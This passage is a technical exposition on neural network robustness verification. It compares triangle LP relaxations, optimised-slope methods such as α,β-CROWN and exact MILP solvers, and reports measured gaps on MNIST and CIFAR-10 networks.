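M is linear in x when the slopes α are fixed and linear in α when the input x is fixed, and both x and α range over boxes. The two expressions are therefore equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

In the example, M = c − 2 − x1 + α(x1 − 1/2). If the slope can depend on the input, the best choice is α = 1 when x1 is above 1/2 and α = 0 when it is below. The minimum over x is then c − 5/2. If the same slope is used for every input, the bound is c − 3 + α/2, which also reaches c − 5/2 at α = 1.

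For a deeper network, the argument applies first to the last hidden layer, with the values allowed by the relaxed earlier layers replacing the input box. Fixing the last layer's slopes leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the argument repeats layer by layer back to the input.

Each neuron's interval must contain every pre-activation that the relaxed earlier layers allow. LP-ALL's intervals satisfy this because their endpoints are the smallest and largest such values. Intervals from interval arithmetic or backward passes also satisfy it because they bound the same values, only less tightly. In all these cases, the best slopes give a final bound equal to the optimum of the LP built on the same intervals.

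### When the intervals add information

An interval [l, u] can also exclude values that the earlier layers still allow, for example when the verifier has computed it with an exact solver or split the neuron. The triangle LP then removes any point outside the interval, but the backward pass still includes it.

Wong and Kolter's derivation misses this case. They argue that the upper side and a lower side of the triangle can't both be tight, so one of the two sides' multipliers must be zero at the optimum. But the upper side meets a lower side at (l, 0) and at (u, u), and an optimum can lie at either point if the interval stops z from going further. Their bound remains valid, but even the best α may then give a looser bound than the LP.

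Suppose a verifier splits the third neuron of the example. In the off case, y3 = 0 and z3 ≤ 0, which means x1 ≤ 1/2. The backward pass gives c − 2 − x1, whose minimum over the original box is c − 3. This is worse than the bound of c − 5/2 before the split, because the pass does not use the new constraint x1 ≤ 1/2.

A multiplier β ≥ 0 for the constraint z3 ≤ 0 fixes this. The bound becomes

c − 2 − x1 + β(x1 − 1/2),

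which equals c − 5/2 at β = 1. β-CROWN adds multipliers of this kind to the backward pass. In the formula for D(w), β is just w3, which the ordinary pass sets to 0 for an off neuron.

In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) solve the one-constraint version exactly. For a linear bound over a box, the best value is a concave, piecewise-linear function of β. Its slope can change only where the coefficient of some input becomes zero, so sorting those values of β is enough to find the maximum. In the example, the coefficient of x1 is β − 1, which gives β = 1. With several constraints, their algorithm improves one multiplier at a time. They report that each round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the LP solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and that the two methods had similar errors.

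The new constraint can also narrow other neurons' intervals. In the off case, x1 lies in [−1, 1/2], so neurons 1 and 2 have the interval [−2, 3/2] instead of [−2, 2]. Redrawing their upper lines lowers the required constant to 15/7, or about 2.14. In the on case, x1 lies in [1/2, 1], both intervals become [−1/2, 2], and the required constant is 19/10. The verifier must prove both cases, so the split reduces the overall required constant from 5/2 to 15/7.

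According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations usually skip this update in the hidden layers because recomputing the intervals for every case takes too long. They compute the intermediate intervals once and then optimise only the final bound. *Clip-and-Verify* instead uses the new constraints to shrink the input box, then evaluates the stored linear bounds over the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues report that this step takes 0.3 seconds for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, while repeating the full propagation takes 10 seconds.

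### Solvers that optimise the multipliers

One way to solve the dual is to optimise w directly. Lagrangian decomposition, which Rudy Bunel and others applied to neural network verification in 2020, takes this approach. It makes two copies of each pre-activation, one computed by the affine layer and one fed into the ReLU, and requires the copies to be equal. Using w as the Lagrange multipliers for these equality constraints gives D(w) again.

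For a given w, the solver compares the values at the triangle's three corners for each neuron and minimises one linear function over the input box. A GPU can do this for many neurons at once. The difference between a neuron's two copies then gives a direction in which to change its multiplier.

With Fast-Lin's multipliers, for example, w3 = 1/4. The minimum over the input box is at x1 = 1, so the first copy of z3 is 1/2. The minimum of y3 − z3/4 over the triangle is at (0, 0), so the second copy is 0. The difference is 1/2, so raising w3 by a small amount raises the bound by half that amount. This agrees with the formula c − 3 + α/2.

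The other approach keeps the backward pass and adjusts its slopes. α-CROWN, which Xu and others introduced in 2021, improves the bound by gradient ascent and keeps every slope between 0 and 1. In the example, a step of size 1 raises α from 1/4 to 3/4 and lowers the required constant from 23/8 to 21/8. A second step would take α to 5/4, so the method stops at 1, where the required constant is 5/2. With c = 2.7, the first step is enough because it raises the bound from −0.175 to 0.075.

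Changing the slopes is convenient because each iteration is an ordinary backward pass. But in a deep network, slopes from different layers multiply each other, so the bound need not be concave in α, and gradient ascent may stop below the best value. D(w) is concave, but a solver must adjust multipliers that the backward pass would set automatically.

The slopes that give the best margin may differ from those that give the best interval for a hidden neuron. If every neuron is unstable in the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, separate slopes for both ends of every second-layer interval would require 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 parameters. The nine margins would require another 9 × 200 = 1,800. Sharing slopes reduces this number but may loosen some bounds.

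### Whether optimised slopes can beat "the LP"

Whether optimised bounds can be tighter than LP bounds depends on where the LP's intermediate intervals came from. In the two-layer example, the task is to bound y4 = ReLU(z4) from above, where z4 = y1 + y2 − y3 − 2:

| Method | Interval for z4 | Upper bound on y4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | [−3, 7/8] | 7/8 |
| LP-LAST with Fast-Lin's interval | [−3, 7/8] | 49/62, about 0.79 |
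| Optimised final slopes, Fast-Lin's interval | [−3, 7/8] | 49/62, about 0.79 |
| Optimised slopes for every bound | [−9/4, 1/2] | 1/2 |
| LP-ALL | [−9/4, 1/2] | 1/2 |

Optimising only the final slopes gives the same bound as LP-LAST, as expected from the minimax argument. Optimising the slopes for the interval as well gives a tighter bound than LP-LAST without solving any LP, because LP-LAST uses the looser interval. The interval's upper end uses α = 1 for neuron 3, and its lower end uses a slope of 1/8 for neurons 1 and 2.

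The proof that no line-based method can beat LP-ALL holds for any choice of slopes, so optimised slopes can at best match LP-ALL without splits or other outside information. If a bound is reported as tighter than "the LP", the LP may have used fixed intervals from CROWN or Wong and Kolter's method, which is the first thing to check. An apparently tighter bound than LP-ALL's on the same problem would suggest numerical error or additional information.

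Splits don't change this comparison if both methods are applied to the same case. The split example's requirement of 15/7 is better than LP-ALL's 5/2 for the unsplit problem, but LP-ALL also gets 15/7 when it solves the two cases separately.

### What leading verifiers use

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on equal-cost cloud machines. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores 0. Tools get no bonus for finishing faster within the time limit.

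α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with multipliers for splits, came first in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its developers, Zhou and colleagues, also list it as the winner in every year from 2021 to 2024.

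According to the 2026 report, the winning verifier optimises the intermediate and final bounds together by gradient ascent. It then splits the problem into cases, uses β-CROWN to include the split constraints, and adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. Optimised slopes are therefore only one part of the tool. For smaller networks, it can also pass α-CROWN's intervals to a MILP solver. Some benchmarks require a Gurobi licence.

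Other successful tools combine different methods. NeuralSAT, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, learns from conflicts between on/off choices, as SAT solvers do, and uses Gurobi for LPs. PyRAT finished third in both years. Its developers say it is based on zonotopes, splits on inputs or ReLUs, and accounts for floating-point rounding. Vibecheck came second in 2026. The top eight tools that year all ran on a machine with a GPU, which suits calculations that process many neurons or cases at once.

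The rankings don't isolate the effect of optimising α, because the scores also depend on finding counterexamples and supporting many kinds of network. Participants also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed at least three of the 25 scored in 2025. One of these, a set of small vision transformers, leaves out most cases with known adversarial examples and those that a basic CROWN-like method can easily verify. The remaining cases therefore test whether a verifier can prove more than a single pass with fixed slopes can.

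## Measuring how far the LP optimum is from the true answer

No layer-wise relaxation can give a tighter bound than LP-ALL, but the theorems that establish this limit do not show how far LP-ALL's bound is from the true answer on a trained network. If the gap is small, a verifier only needs a faster way to compute the LP optimum, whereas if it is large, better slopes and more processors will produce few new certificates.

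One way to measure the LP's distance from the exact answer is as a share of Fast-Lin's distance. In the example network, Fast-Lin requires a constant of 23/8, the triangle LP requires 5/2, and exact verification requires 3/2. Fast-Lin is therefore 11/8 above the exact answer. Solving the LP reduces this distance by 3/8, or about 27%, and no choice of slopes can remove the other 73%. Salman and colleagues published bounds that allow the same calculation for trained networks, from experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years.

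### Attacks and exact solvers as reference points

The LP optimum is a lower bound on the smallest margin in the perturbation box, so we need an upper bound to judge how far it is from the true minimum. PGD provides one by searching the box for an input with a negative margin. It starts somewhere in the box, repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the margin according to its gradient, and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If PGD finds an input that fools the network, the image is certainly vulnerable, but the image may still be vulnerable if PGD finds none.

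The example network with c = 1.4 has a true minimum margin of −0.1. From the starting point (1/4, 0), neurons 1 and 2 are on, so PGD raises x1 to 1, where the margin is −0.1. From (−1/4, 0), all three neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so PGD stays there, with a margin of 1.4, and misses the attack.

The exact verifier used for comparison is MIPVerify, which Vincent Tjeng and others published in 2019. If it finishes, it determines whether an image is robust, but Salman and colleagues limited the solver to one hour. Each test image is therefore proven vulnerable, proven robust or left undecided. The robust error is at least the share of images that are misclassified or proven vulnerable, and at most that share plus the undecided share. A relaxed verifier gives only an upper bound, because any image it fails to certify could be an error.

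### The networks and the computation

Most of the robust-error experiment uses MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the architecture that needs 209 LPs per image. Salman and colleagues trained these networks in three ways:

- Normal training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on unmodified images.
- PGD training uses the adversarial examples that PGD finds during training.
- Wong–Kolter training minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's relaxed bounds, which pushes the network towards margins that their verifier can certify.

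They compared LP-ALL with Wong and Kolter's backward pass, which they call LP-GREEDY. They ran LP-ALL with the open-source solver ECOS on a 1,000-node cluster, where each node had two virtual processors and 7 GB of memory. The cluster processed about 100 million jobs across all the experiments, most of them lasting seconds.

Differences of tens of percentage points between two methods are far too large for rounding errors in ECOS to explain.

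### Robust error on MNIST

The table gives the results for the two-layer networks as percentages of the test images. A single figure under MIPVerify means the solver decided every image. The last column is the share of LP-GREEDY's excess error that LP-ALL removes, calculated as in the example. Where MIPVerify left images undecided, the share is a range, because the true error could lie anywhere in MIPVerify's interval.

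| Training | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD (at least) | MIPVerify | LP-ALL (at most) | LP-GREEDY (at most) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 | 35–40% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 | 18–37% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 | 3–27% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 | 36–44% |
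| PGD | 0.05 | 1.62 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 | 36–45% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 | 18–26% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 | 28% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.2 | 15.72 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 | 78% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 | 95% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.4 | 67.97 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 | 90% |

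The rows for normal training are for one network tested at three values of ε. Each of the other rows is for a different network, because Salman and colleagues tested each of those networks at the ε used to train it.

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is between 16.25% and 34.37%. LP-ALL gives an upper bound of 61.59%, and LP-GREEDY gives 71.34%. MIPVerify left 18% of the images undecided, but even if all of them were vulnerable, LP-ALL's bound would be 27 percentage points too high. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so MIPVerify proved at least 2,722 images robust that LP-ALL could not certify.

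The undecided images matter more for the normally trained network at ε = 0.05. The true error there is between 53.37% and 94.04%, so LP-ALL's bound of 97.95% is between 4 and 45 points too high. That range is so wide that this row is weak evidence either way. At ε = 0.02, MIPVerify left only 3% of the images undecided, and LP-ALL's bound is at least 13 points too high.

Salman and colleagues also tested a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, its robust error is between 14.36% and 30.81%, while LP-ALL gives 60.14% and LP-GREEDY gives 67.50%. LP-ALL therefore closes 14–20% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the true robust error. The remaining gap of at least 29 points comes from relaxing each neuron separately, as in the example network, because the intervals of a first hidden layer are exact.

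Salman and colleagues conclude from these results that the LP's improvement is too small to close the gap. The figures support this conclusion for networks with normal or PGD training, where LP-ALL closes less than half of the gap in every case, even if we count all undecided images as vulnerable.

### Where the LP comes close to the exact answer

The results differ for networks with Wong–Kolter training, where LP-ALL comes close to the exact error. At ε = 0.3, the exact error is 59.85%, and the upper bound is 60.17% with LP-ALL and 66.85% with LP-GREEDY. LP-ALL fails to certify 32 of the 4,015 robust images, while LP-GREEDY fails to certify 700. At ε = 0.4, LP-ALL certifies 1,638 of the 1,683 robust images, and LP-GREEDY certifies 1,211.

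Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the relative improvement is much more significant at large ε, but they discount it because the absolute improvement is only 4 to 7 points and the networks have large errors anyway. The second reason has some merit, since the network trained at ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unperturbed digits. But this is a flaw in the network, and the relaxation is nearly exact there, at least for deciding which images are robust.

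At ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY misses few robust images, even though the share of 28% is similar to the shares for PGD training. LP-GREEDY certifies 8,168 of the 8,555 robust images and LP-ALL certifies 8,276, so both certify more than 95%. For the PGD-trained network at the same radius, LP-ALL certifies between 46% and 59% of the robust images, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust.

These figures depend only on whether each bound is positive, so they don't measure how loose the bounds are. In the example, the LP's bound is always 1 below the true minimum margin. That error prevents certification if c is between 3/2 and 5/2, but not if c = 4. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a verifier's robust error is nearly exact because its bounds are tight or because few images have margins small enough for the looseness to matter.

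The networks for which every exact answer is known are also a biased sample. MIPVerify settled every image only for the networks with Wong–Kolter training. As Salman and colleagues note, the training method strongly affects how long MILP takes, and networks trained on relaxed bounds are among the fast ones. A relaxation is also most likely to do well on these networks, so results from fully solved networks alone would give too favourable an impression of the LP.

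The barrier therefore depends on the network as well as the method. Solving the LP exactly leaves most of the gap for networks with normal or PGD training, but removes 78–95% of it for networks with Wong–Kolter training at ε = 0.2 or more. A user deciding whether LP-ALL is worth the computation has to know how the network was trained.

### PGD can be further from the truth than the LP

When no exact answer is available, it is tempting to treat the PGD result as the truth and blame the relaxation for the whole difference. The solved networks show how misleading this can be:

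| Training radius | Vulnerable images PGD missed, in points | Robust images LP-ALL missed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| 0.2 | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.45 |

LP-ALL's bound is closer than PGD's to the exact error at every radius except ε = 0.1, one of the four tested. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL's bound is 2.88 points above PGD's, and nearly nine-tenths of that gap comes from attacks that PGD missed.

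On the two-layer networks with normal or PGD training, MIPVerify found few attacks that PGD had missed, and raised PGD's lower bound by at most 0.39 percentage points. But the search stopped after an hour, so some of the undecided images may also be vulnerable. On the network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, MIPVerify raised PGD's lower bound from 11.51% to 14.36% despite the time limit.

### The minimum distortion that fools the network

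In their second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for each image's minimum adversarial distortion, or robustness radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm that makes the network fail. The largest ε that a relaxed verifier can certify is a lower bound on this radius, and the smallest ε at which PGD finds an attack is an upper bound.

Unlike the robust error at a fixed ε, this measure does not saturate when nearly every image passes or fails. It also let Salman and colleagues test larger networks, including convolutional ones, and add LP-LAST, which solves only the final LPs exactly. But each image needs a search over ε, with a new set of LPs for every value tried, so they used only ten images per network.

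The percentage gap for one image is the difference between PGD's radius and the verifier's, divided by PGD's radius. A gap of 50% means PGD needed a perturbation twice as large as the verifier could certify. The table shows mean radii and median gaps for some of the networks. CNN-SMALL has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and the ten outputs.

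| Network and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | Median gap, LP-GREEDY | Median gap, LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-SMALL, normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| MNIST CNN-SMALL, PGD | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 52.5% | 44.4% |
| MNIST CNN-SMALL, Wong–Kolter | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500, normal | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 74.6% | 63.1% |
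| MNIST, nine layers of 500, PGD | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 84.6% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL, normal | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 49.4% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL, PGD | 0.0243 | 0.0265 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 34.5% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-SMALL, Wong–Kolter | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 52.9% | 43.1% |

For the normally trained MNIST network in the first row, LP-ALL certifies a radius 26% larger than LP-GREEDY's on average. On a scale of 256 grey levels, LP-ALL certifies changes of about 5 levels per pixel and LP-GREEDY about 4, while PGD needs about 13 to find a misclassified image. LP-ALL's gain covers only a tenth of the distance between LP-GREEDY and PGD.

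Across all MNIST networks with normal or PGD training, LP-ALL's median gaps correspond to PGD radii 1.5 to 4.8 times the certified radii. With Wong–Kolter training, the factor is 1.2 to 1.4. On CIFAR-10, it is 1.3 to 2.1.

Wong–Kolter training does not consistently keep its advantage on CIFAR-10. For CNN-SMALL, LP-ALL's median gap is 43.1% with Wong–Kolter training and 24.7% with PGD training. One possible reason is that these networks are tested at radii far larger than the one used in training, and training that tightens the relaxation at one radius may not keep it tight at a much larger one. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, while the mean radius that LP-ALL certifies for the Wong–Kolter network is 0.078, more than twice as large.

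Salman and colleagues also measured untrained networks with random weights. The gaps in these networks were similar in size to those in networks trained for accuracy, so such training does not create the looseness. On the widest random MNIST network they tested, the radius from PGD was about four times the radius from LP-ALL.

### Depth, width and the intermediate intervals

LP-LAST shows how much of the improvement comes from solving the final LP. For the normally trained MNIST CNN-SMALL, it raises the mean certified radius by 9%, while LP-ALL raises it by 26%, so about two-thirds of LP-ALL's gain comes from its better intermediate intervals. For the nine-layer network with PGD training, the increases are 6% for LP-LAST and 37% for LP-ALL, so the intervals again account for most of the gain, as in the two-layer example.

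LP-ALL's gap also grows with depth. For the MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median gap rises from 45.6% with two hidden layers to 57.0% with nine under normal training, and from 33.0% to 64.0% under PGD training. With Wong–Kolter training, it rises only from 21.3% to 26.3%. One would expect this growth if each layer's looseness widens the next layer's triangles, but the gap might also grow because PGD attacks are less effective on deeper networks.

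Width has a similar effect on MNIST. When Salman and colleagues widened a normally trained convolutional network by factors of 2, 4 and 8, LP-ALL's median gap rose from 52.7% to 60.4%, 63.1% and 69.4%. The CIFAR-10 results show no such pattern. With ten images per network, small differences between two architectures mean little.

### What the search could have hidden

Salman and colleagues searched only coarsely for the LP-LAST and LP-ALL radii because these methods take so long to run. They stopped when the change in ε fell below 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, whereas for LP-GREEDY and PGD they used a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

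The coarse search explains why LP-LAST and LP-ALL often have identical results. For MNIST CNN-SMALL with Wong–Kolter training, both have a mean radius of 0.16083, exactly 1.05 times LP-GREEDY's 0.15317. Many other entries are also 1.05 times LP-GREEDY's. The search appears to have stopped one step above LP-GREEDY for all ten images, in which case a method that could certify 8% more than LP-GREEDY would have received the same score as one that could certify 5% more. The ties therefore do not show that better intermediate intervals are useless for these networks.

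The tolerance also explains why LP-GREEDY has a larger mean radius than LP-LAST on one random CIFAR-10 network (0.00893 against 0.00852), even though LP-LAST's exact LP can't be weaker than LP-GREEDY's backward pass over the same intervals. The difference is 4.6%, just within the tolerance.

Hidden gains of this size would not change the overall result. Raising LP-GREEDY's radius by another 5% would lower the median gap for the Wong–Kolter CNN-SMALL from 26.2% to about 22.7%. For the normally trained CNN-SMALL, it would add 0.0007 to the mean radius, which is 0.034 below PGD's.

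The use of PGD is a more serious limitation because, without an exact reference, the true distortion could lie anywhere between LP-ALL's radius and PGD's. The 61.4% gap is therefore an upper limit on the looseness of the LP, and some of it may come from the attack. Results are also missing for three of the larger MNIST networks with Wong–Kolter training, the setting where the LP did best in the first experiment.

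### Later evidence on who is responsible for the gap

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how much of such a gap is due to the attack and how much to the verifier. On networks that are hard to verify, it compares α,β-CROWN, the competition winner that combines optimised slopes with case splitting, with a new verifier, Hybrid MILP. Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then computes bounds for the remaining images with small MILPs, in which a few important ReLUs are exact and the rest keep their triangles.

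The figures are percentages of the first 100 test images. The second column gives the share of images on which the network could still be robust because the attacks found no adversarial example. A network named 5×100 has 500 ReLUs.

| Network | Robust at most | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 90 | 40 | 77 |
| MNIST 5×200 | 96 | 50 | 88 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 86 | 28 | 71 |
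| MNIST 8×200 | 91 | 37 | 83 |
| MNIST 6×500 | 94 | 44 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 62 | 42 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 25 | 25 | 25 |

For the 5×100 network at ε = 0.026, α,β-CROWN left 50 images undecided, finding neither a proof of robustness nor an attack. Hybrid MILP left 13 undecided, so at least 37 of the 50 were robust. On the five MNIST networks, between 74% and 85% of the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided were robust, so most of the gap came from the verifier's failure to prove robustness. On CNN-B-Adv, at least 45% of the undecided images were robust.

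This makes it more likely that the large gaps Salman and colleagues found also come mainly from the relaxation. It isn't proof, because the networks and radii differ and because α,β-CROWN also splits cases, so its result is not the optimum of a single triangle LP. Liao and colleagues do not report LP-ALL's score on these networks, so we can't say what share of the gap the LP closes without a direct comparison.

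Exact verification is still impractical even for some small networks. On the 5×100 network, Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP encoding for up to 10,000 seconds per image, nearly three times the limit in the 2019 experiment. The encoding verified 40% of the images, the same share as α,β-CROWN. The exact verifier nnenum verified 49%, taking almost 5,000 seconds per image on average. Even with Hybrid MILP, we know only that between 77% and 90% of the images are robust.

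The ResNet in the last row has 107,496 ReLUs, over 200 times as many as the 5×100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every image in an average of two seconds. The ResNet had been trained with Wong's method to make it easy to verify. This training again reduced accuracy, and the network classifies only 29% of the unperturbed images correctly. The result agrees with the 2019 results for Wong–Kolter training and shows that the number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how well a relaxation will work.

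Liao and colleagues also confirm that intermediate intervals matter. On the 5×100 network, they bounded the third layer twice, once with second-layer intervals from LPs and once with second-layer intervals from their small MILPs. The MILP intervals gave much tighter bounds.

### Looseness measured by tighter verifiers

When exact verification is too slow, a tighter sound verifier can still show that the LP is loose. If it certifies an image that the LP does not, the network is robust on that image and the LP failed to prove it. The number of such images is a lower bound on how many robust images the LP misses, because the tighter verifier may miss some too.

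In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) compare the LP with a relaxation that keeps the triangles and adds constraints on selected products of neuron values. With the same intervals, this relaxation's bound can't be weaker than the LP's. They report higher certified accuracy with it than with the LP on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and describe LP relaxations as often too conservative.

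Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, relax small groups of neurons jointly within the verifier Marabou. They too treat the convex relaxation barrier as a current limit on single-neuron methods. On MNIST networks, their version solved 49% more queries than the basic version and ran 17% faster. But Marabou also splits cases, so tighter bounds help it finish within the time limit. The 49% therefore reflects speed as well as tightness, and doesn't measure the share of robust images that the LP misses.

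The largest gains come from a different threat model, ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without special control of their sensitivity, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports verified accuracy 17% to 57.5% higher than that of earlier leading methods.

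Chiu and colleagues show that α-CROWN's optimised lines already give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of a layer's ReLU outputs over the box formed by the neurons' separate intervals, so better lines can't help. They trace the remaining looseness to the box itself, which contains combinations of pre-activations that no input produces. If the possible pre-activations fill a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for a layer of 100 neurons. This factor does not apply directly to the ℓ∞ experiments of Salman and colleagues, which start from a box of inputs. But an affine layer usually turns a box of inputs into another shape, such as the diamond of pairs (z1, z2) in the example network.

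## Finding why a certificate failed and choosing a tighter method

With c = 2, the example network is robust with a worst-case margin of 1/2, but the triangle LP gives a bound of −1/2, so the verifier answers "unknown". On a trained network, nobody knows the true margin in advance, and the same answer could have several causes:

| Cause | How it shows | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The input is vulnerable | An attack finds a permitted input with a margin of zero or less | A smaller ε or a different network, since no verifier can help |
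| Poor slopes | Optimising the slopes raises the bound while the intervals stay fixed | Optimised slopes, or an LP solver for the last step |
| Loose intermediate intervals | Recomputing the intervals raises the bound or makes neurons stable | Optimised slopes, LPs or small MILPs for the hidden neurons |
| The LP itself is too weak | LP-ALL's bound is still negative, and no attack succeeds | A relaxation that uses more information, or splitting |

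Several of these can hold at once, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest test.

### Ruling out a real attack

The usual test is PGD from many random starting points. The bound calculation also gives a candidate with no extra computation, the input at which the relaxed margin is smallest. The real network's margin at that input, as at any permitted input, is an upper bound on the true minimum margin.

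In the example, the LP reaches its minimum at the input (1, 0), where the real network's margin is c − 3/2. With c = 1.4 this input is an attack. With c = 2 its margin is 1/2, so the true minimum lies between −1/2 and 1/2. (It is in fact 1/2, but the test can't show that.)

The LP's solution also contains a value for every neuron. If every y in it equals ReLU(z), these are the values the real network computes at that input, and a negative margin means the input is a real counterexample. A failed LP therefore returns either a counterexample or at least one neuron whose y differs from ReLU(z).

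### Separating poor slopes from loose intervals

Optimising the slopes with the intervals held fixed tests whether poor slopes caused the failure. The best slopes give the same bound as the LP built on those intervals, so if gradient ascent stalls, solving that LP shows whether better slopes could still tighten the bound.

The next test is to recompute the intervals. In the two-layer version of the example, tighter intervals account for about three-quarters of LP-ALL's improvement over Fast-Lin, and better final slopes account for the rest.

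Recomputing every interval takes a lot of computation, but the backward pass shows which intervals are most worth tightening. They belong to the unstable neurons whose upper lines reduce the bound's constant term the most.

Liao and colleagues show how much intermediate intervals can matter. On the MNIST network 5×100, α,β-CROWN left 50% of the images undecided and took 1,026 seconds on average. Refined β-CROWN, which first computes very accurate intervals for the early neurons with full MILPs and then splits cases, left 13% undecided and took 92 seconds on average. On 8×200, the undecided share fell from 54% to 16%. These MILPs treat ReLUs exactly, so LP-ALL's intervals could not provide all of this gain. Liao and colleagues also report that the refined version cannot handle their network with 3,000 ReLUs.

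### Reading the LP's solution

When LP-ALL's bound is negative and no attack works, the LP's solution shows which ReLUs have an LP output y that differs from the true output ReLU(z). Liao and colleagues use this error to score each neuron. In the last hidden layer, a neuron with a negative coefficient in the margin scores the size of that coefficient times y − ReLU(z). A neuron with a positive coefficient scores 0, because its y is already correct in the LP's solution. For neurons in earlier layers, the method traces the effect of correcting y through the later layers.

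They prove that the score is at least the improvement from treating that ReLU exactly while the intervals stay fixed. If a neuron scores 0, treating only that neuron exactly therefore can't improve the bound while the intervals stay fixed. At the LP's solution (1, 0), neurons 1 and 2 of the example score 1/2 each and neuron 3 scores 0.

A high score does not guarantee an improvement. If we make neuron 1 exact, the LP solution can move to the input (1, 1), where y1 = 2 is correct but the second triangle allows y2 = 1 instead of 0, so the bound stays at c − 5/2.

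Going beyond the LP takes information that the triangles discard. The example shows how much different additions are worth:

| Added to the triangle LP | Required constant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/2 |
| On/off split of neuron 1 | 5/2 |
| On/off split of neuron 3, with the triangles redrawn | 15/7, about 2.14 |
| Hull of each ReLU over its inputs | 2 |
| Semidefinite constraints on products | 1/2 + √2, about 1.91 |
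| Joint hull of neurons 1 and 2 | 3/2 (exact) |
| On/off splits of neurons 1 and 2 | 3/2 (exact) |
| Hull of each ReLU over its inputs, and a split of neuron 1 | 3/2 (exact) |

### Relaxing a ReLU over its inputs

The triangle for neuron 1 depends only on z1 = x1 + x2, so it allows the same outputs at (1, 0) as at (1/2, 1/2). Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead take the convex hull of the graph of the neuron's output as a function of all its inputs.

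Let z = w·x + b, where each input xᵢ ranges independently over its own interval. The low end of that interval is the end where wᵢxᵢ is smaller, and the high end is the other. Let tᵢ be the fraction of the way xᵢ has moved from its low end to its high end, and let dᵢ be the amount z rises when xᵢ moves the whole way. Then z = l + Σdᵢtᵢ, where l is the smallest value of z, and the largest value is u = l + Σdᵢ.

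For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Theorem 1 uses every set I and further input h for which ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0. In other words, moving h to its low end turns the neuron off. Each such pair gives the inequality

y ≤ (sum of dᵢtᵢ over I) + ℓ(I)·t_h.

The theorem says that these inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the input intervals, describe the convex hull exactly.

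It is easy to check that each inequality is valid. Its right-hand side is never negative, so we only need to show that it is at least z. The inputs outside I and h raise z most at their high ends, so

z ≤ (sum of dᵢtᵢ over I) + ℓ(I) − d_h(1 − t_h).

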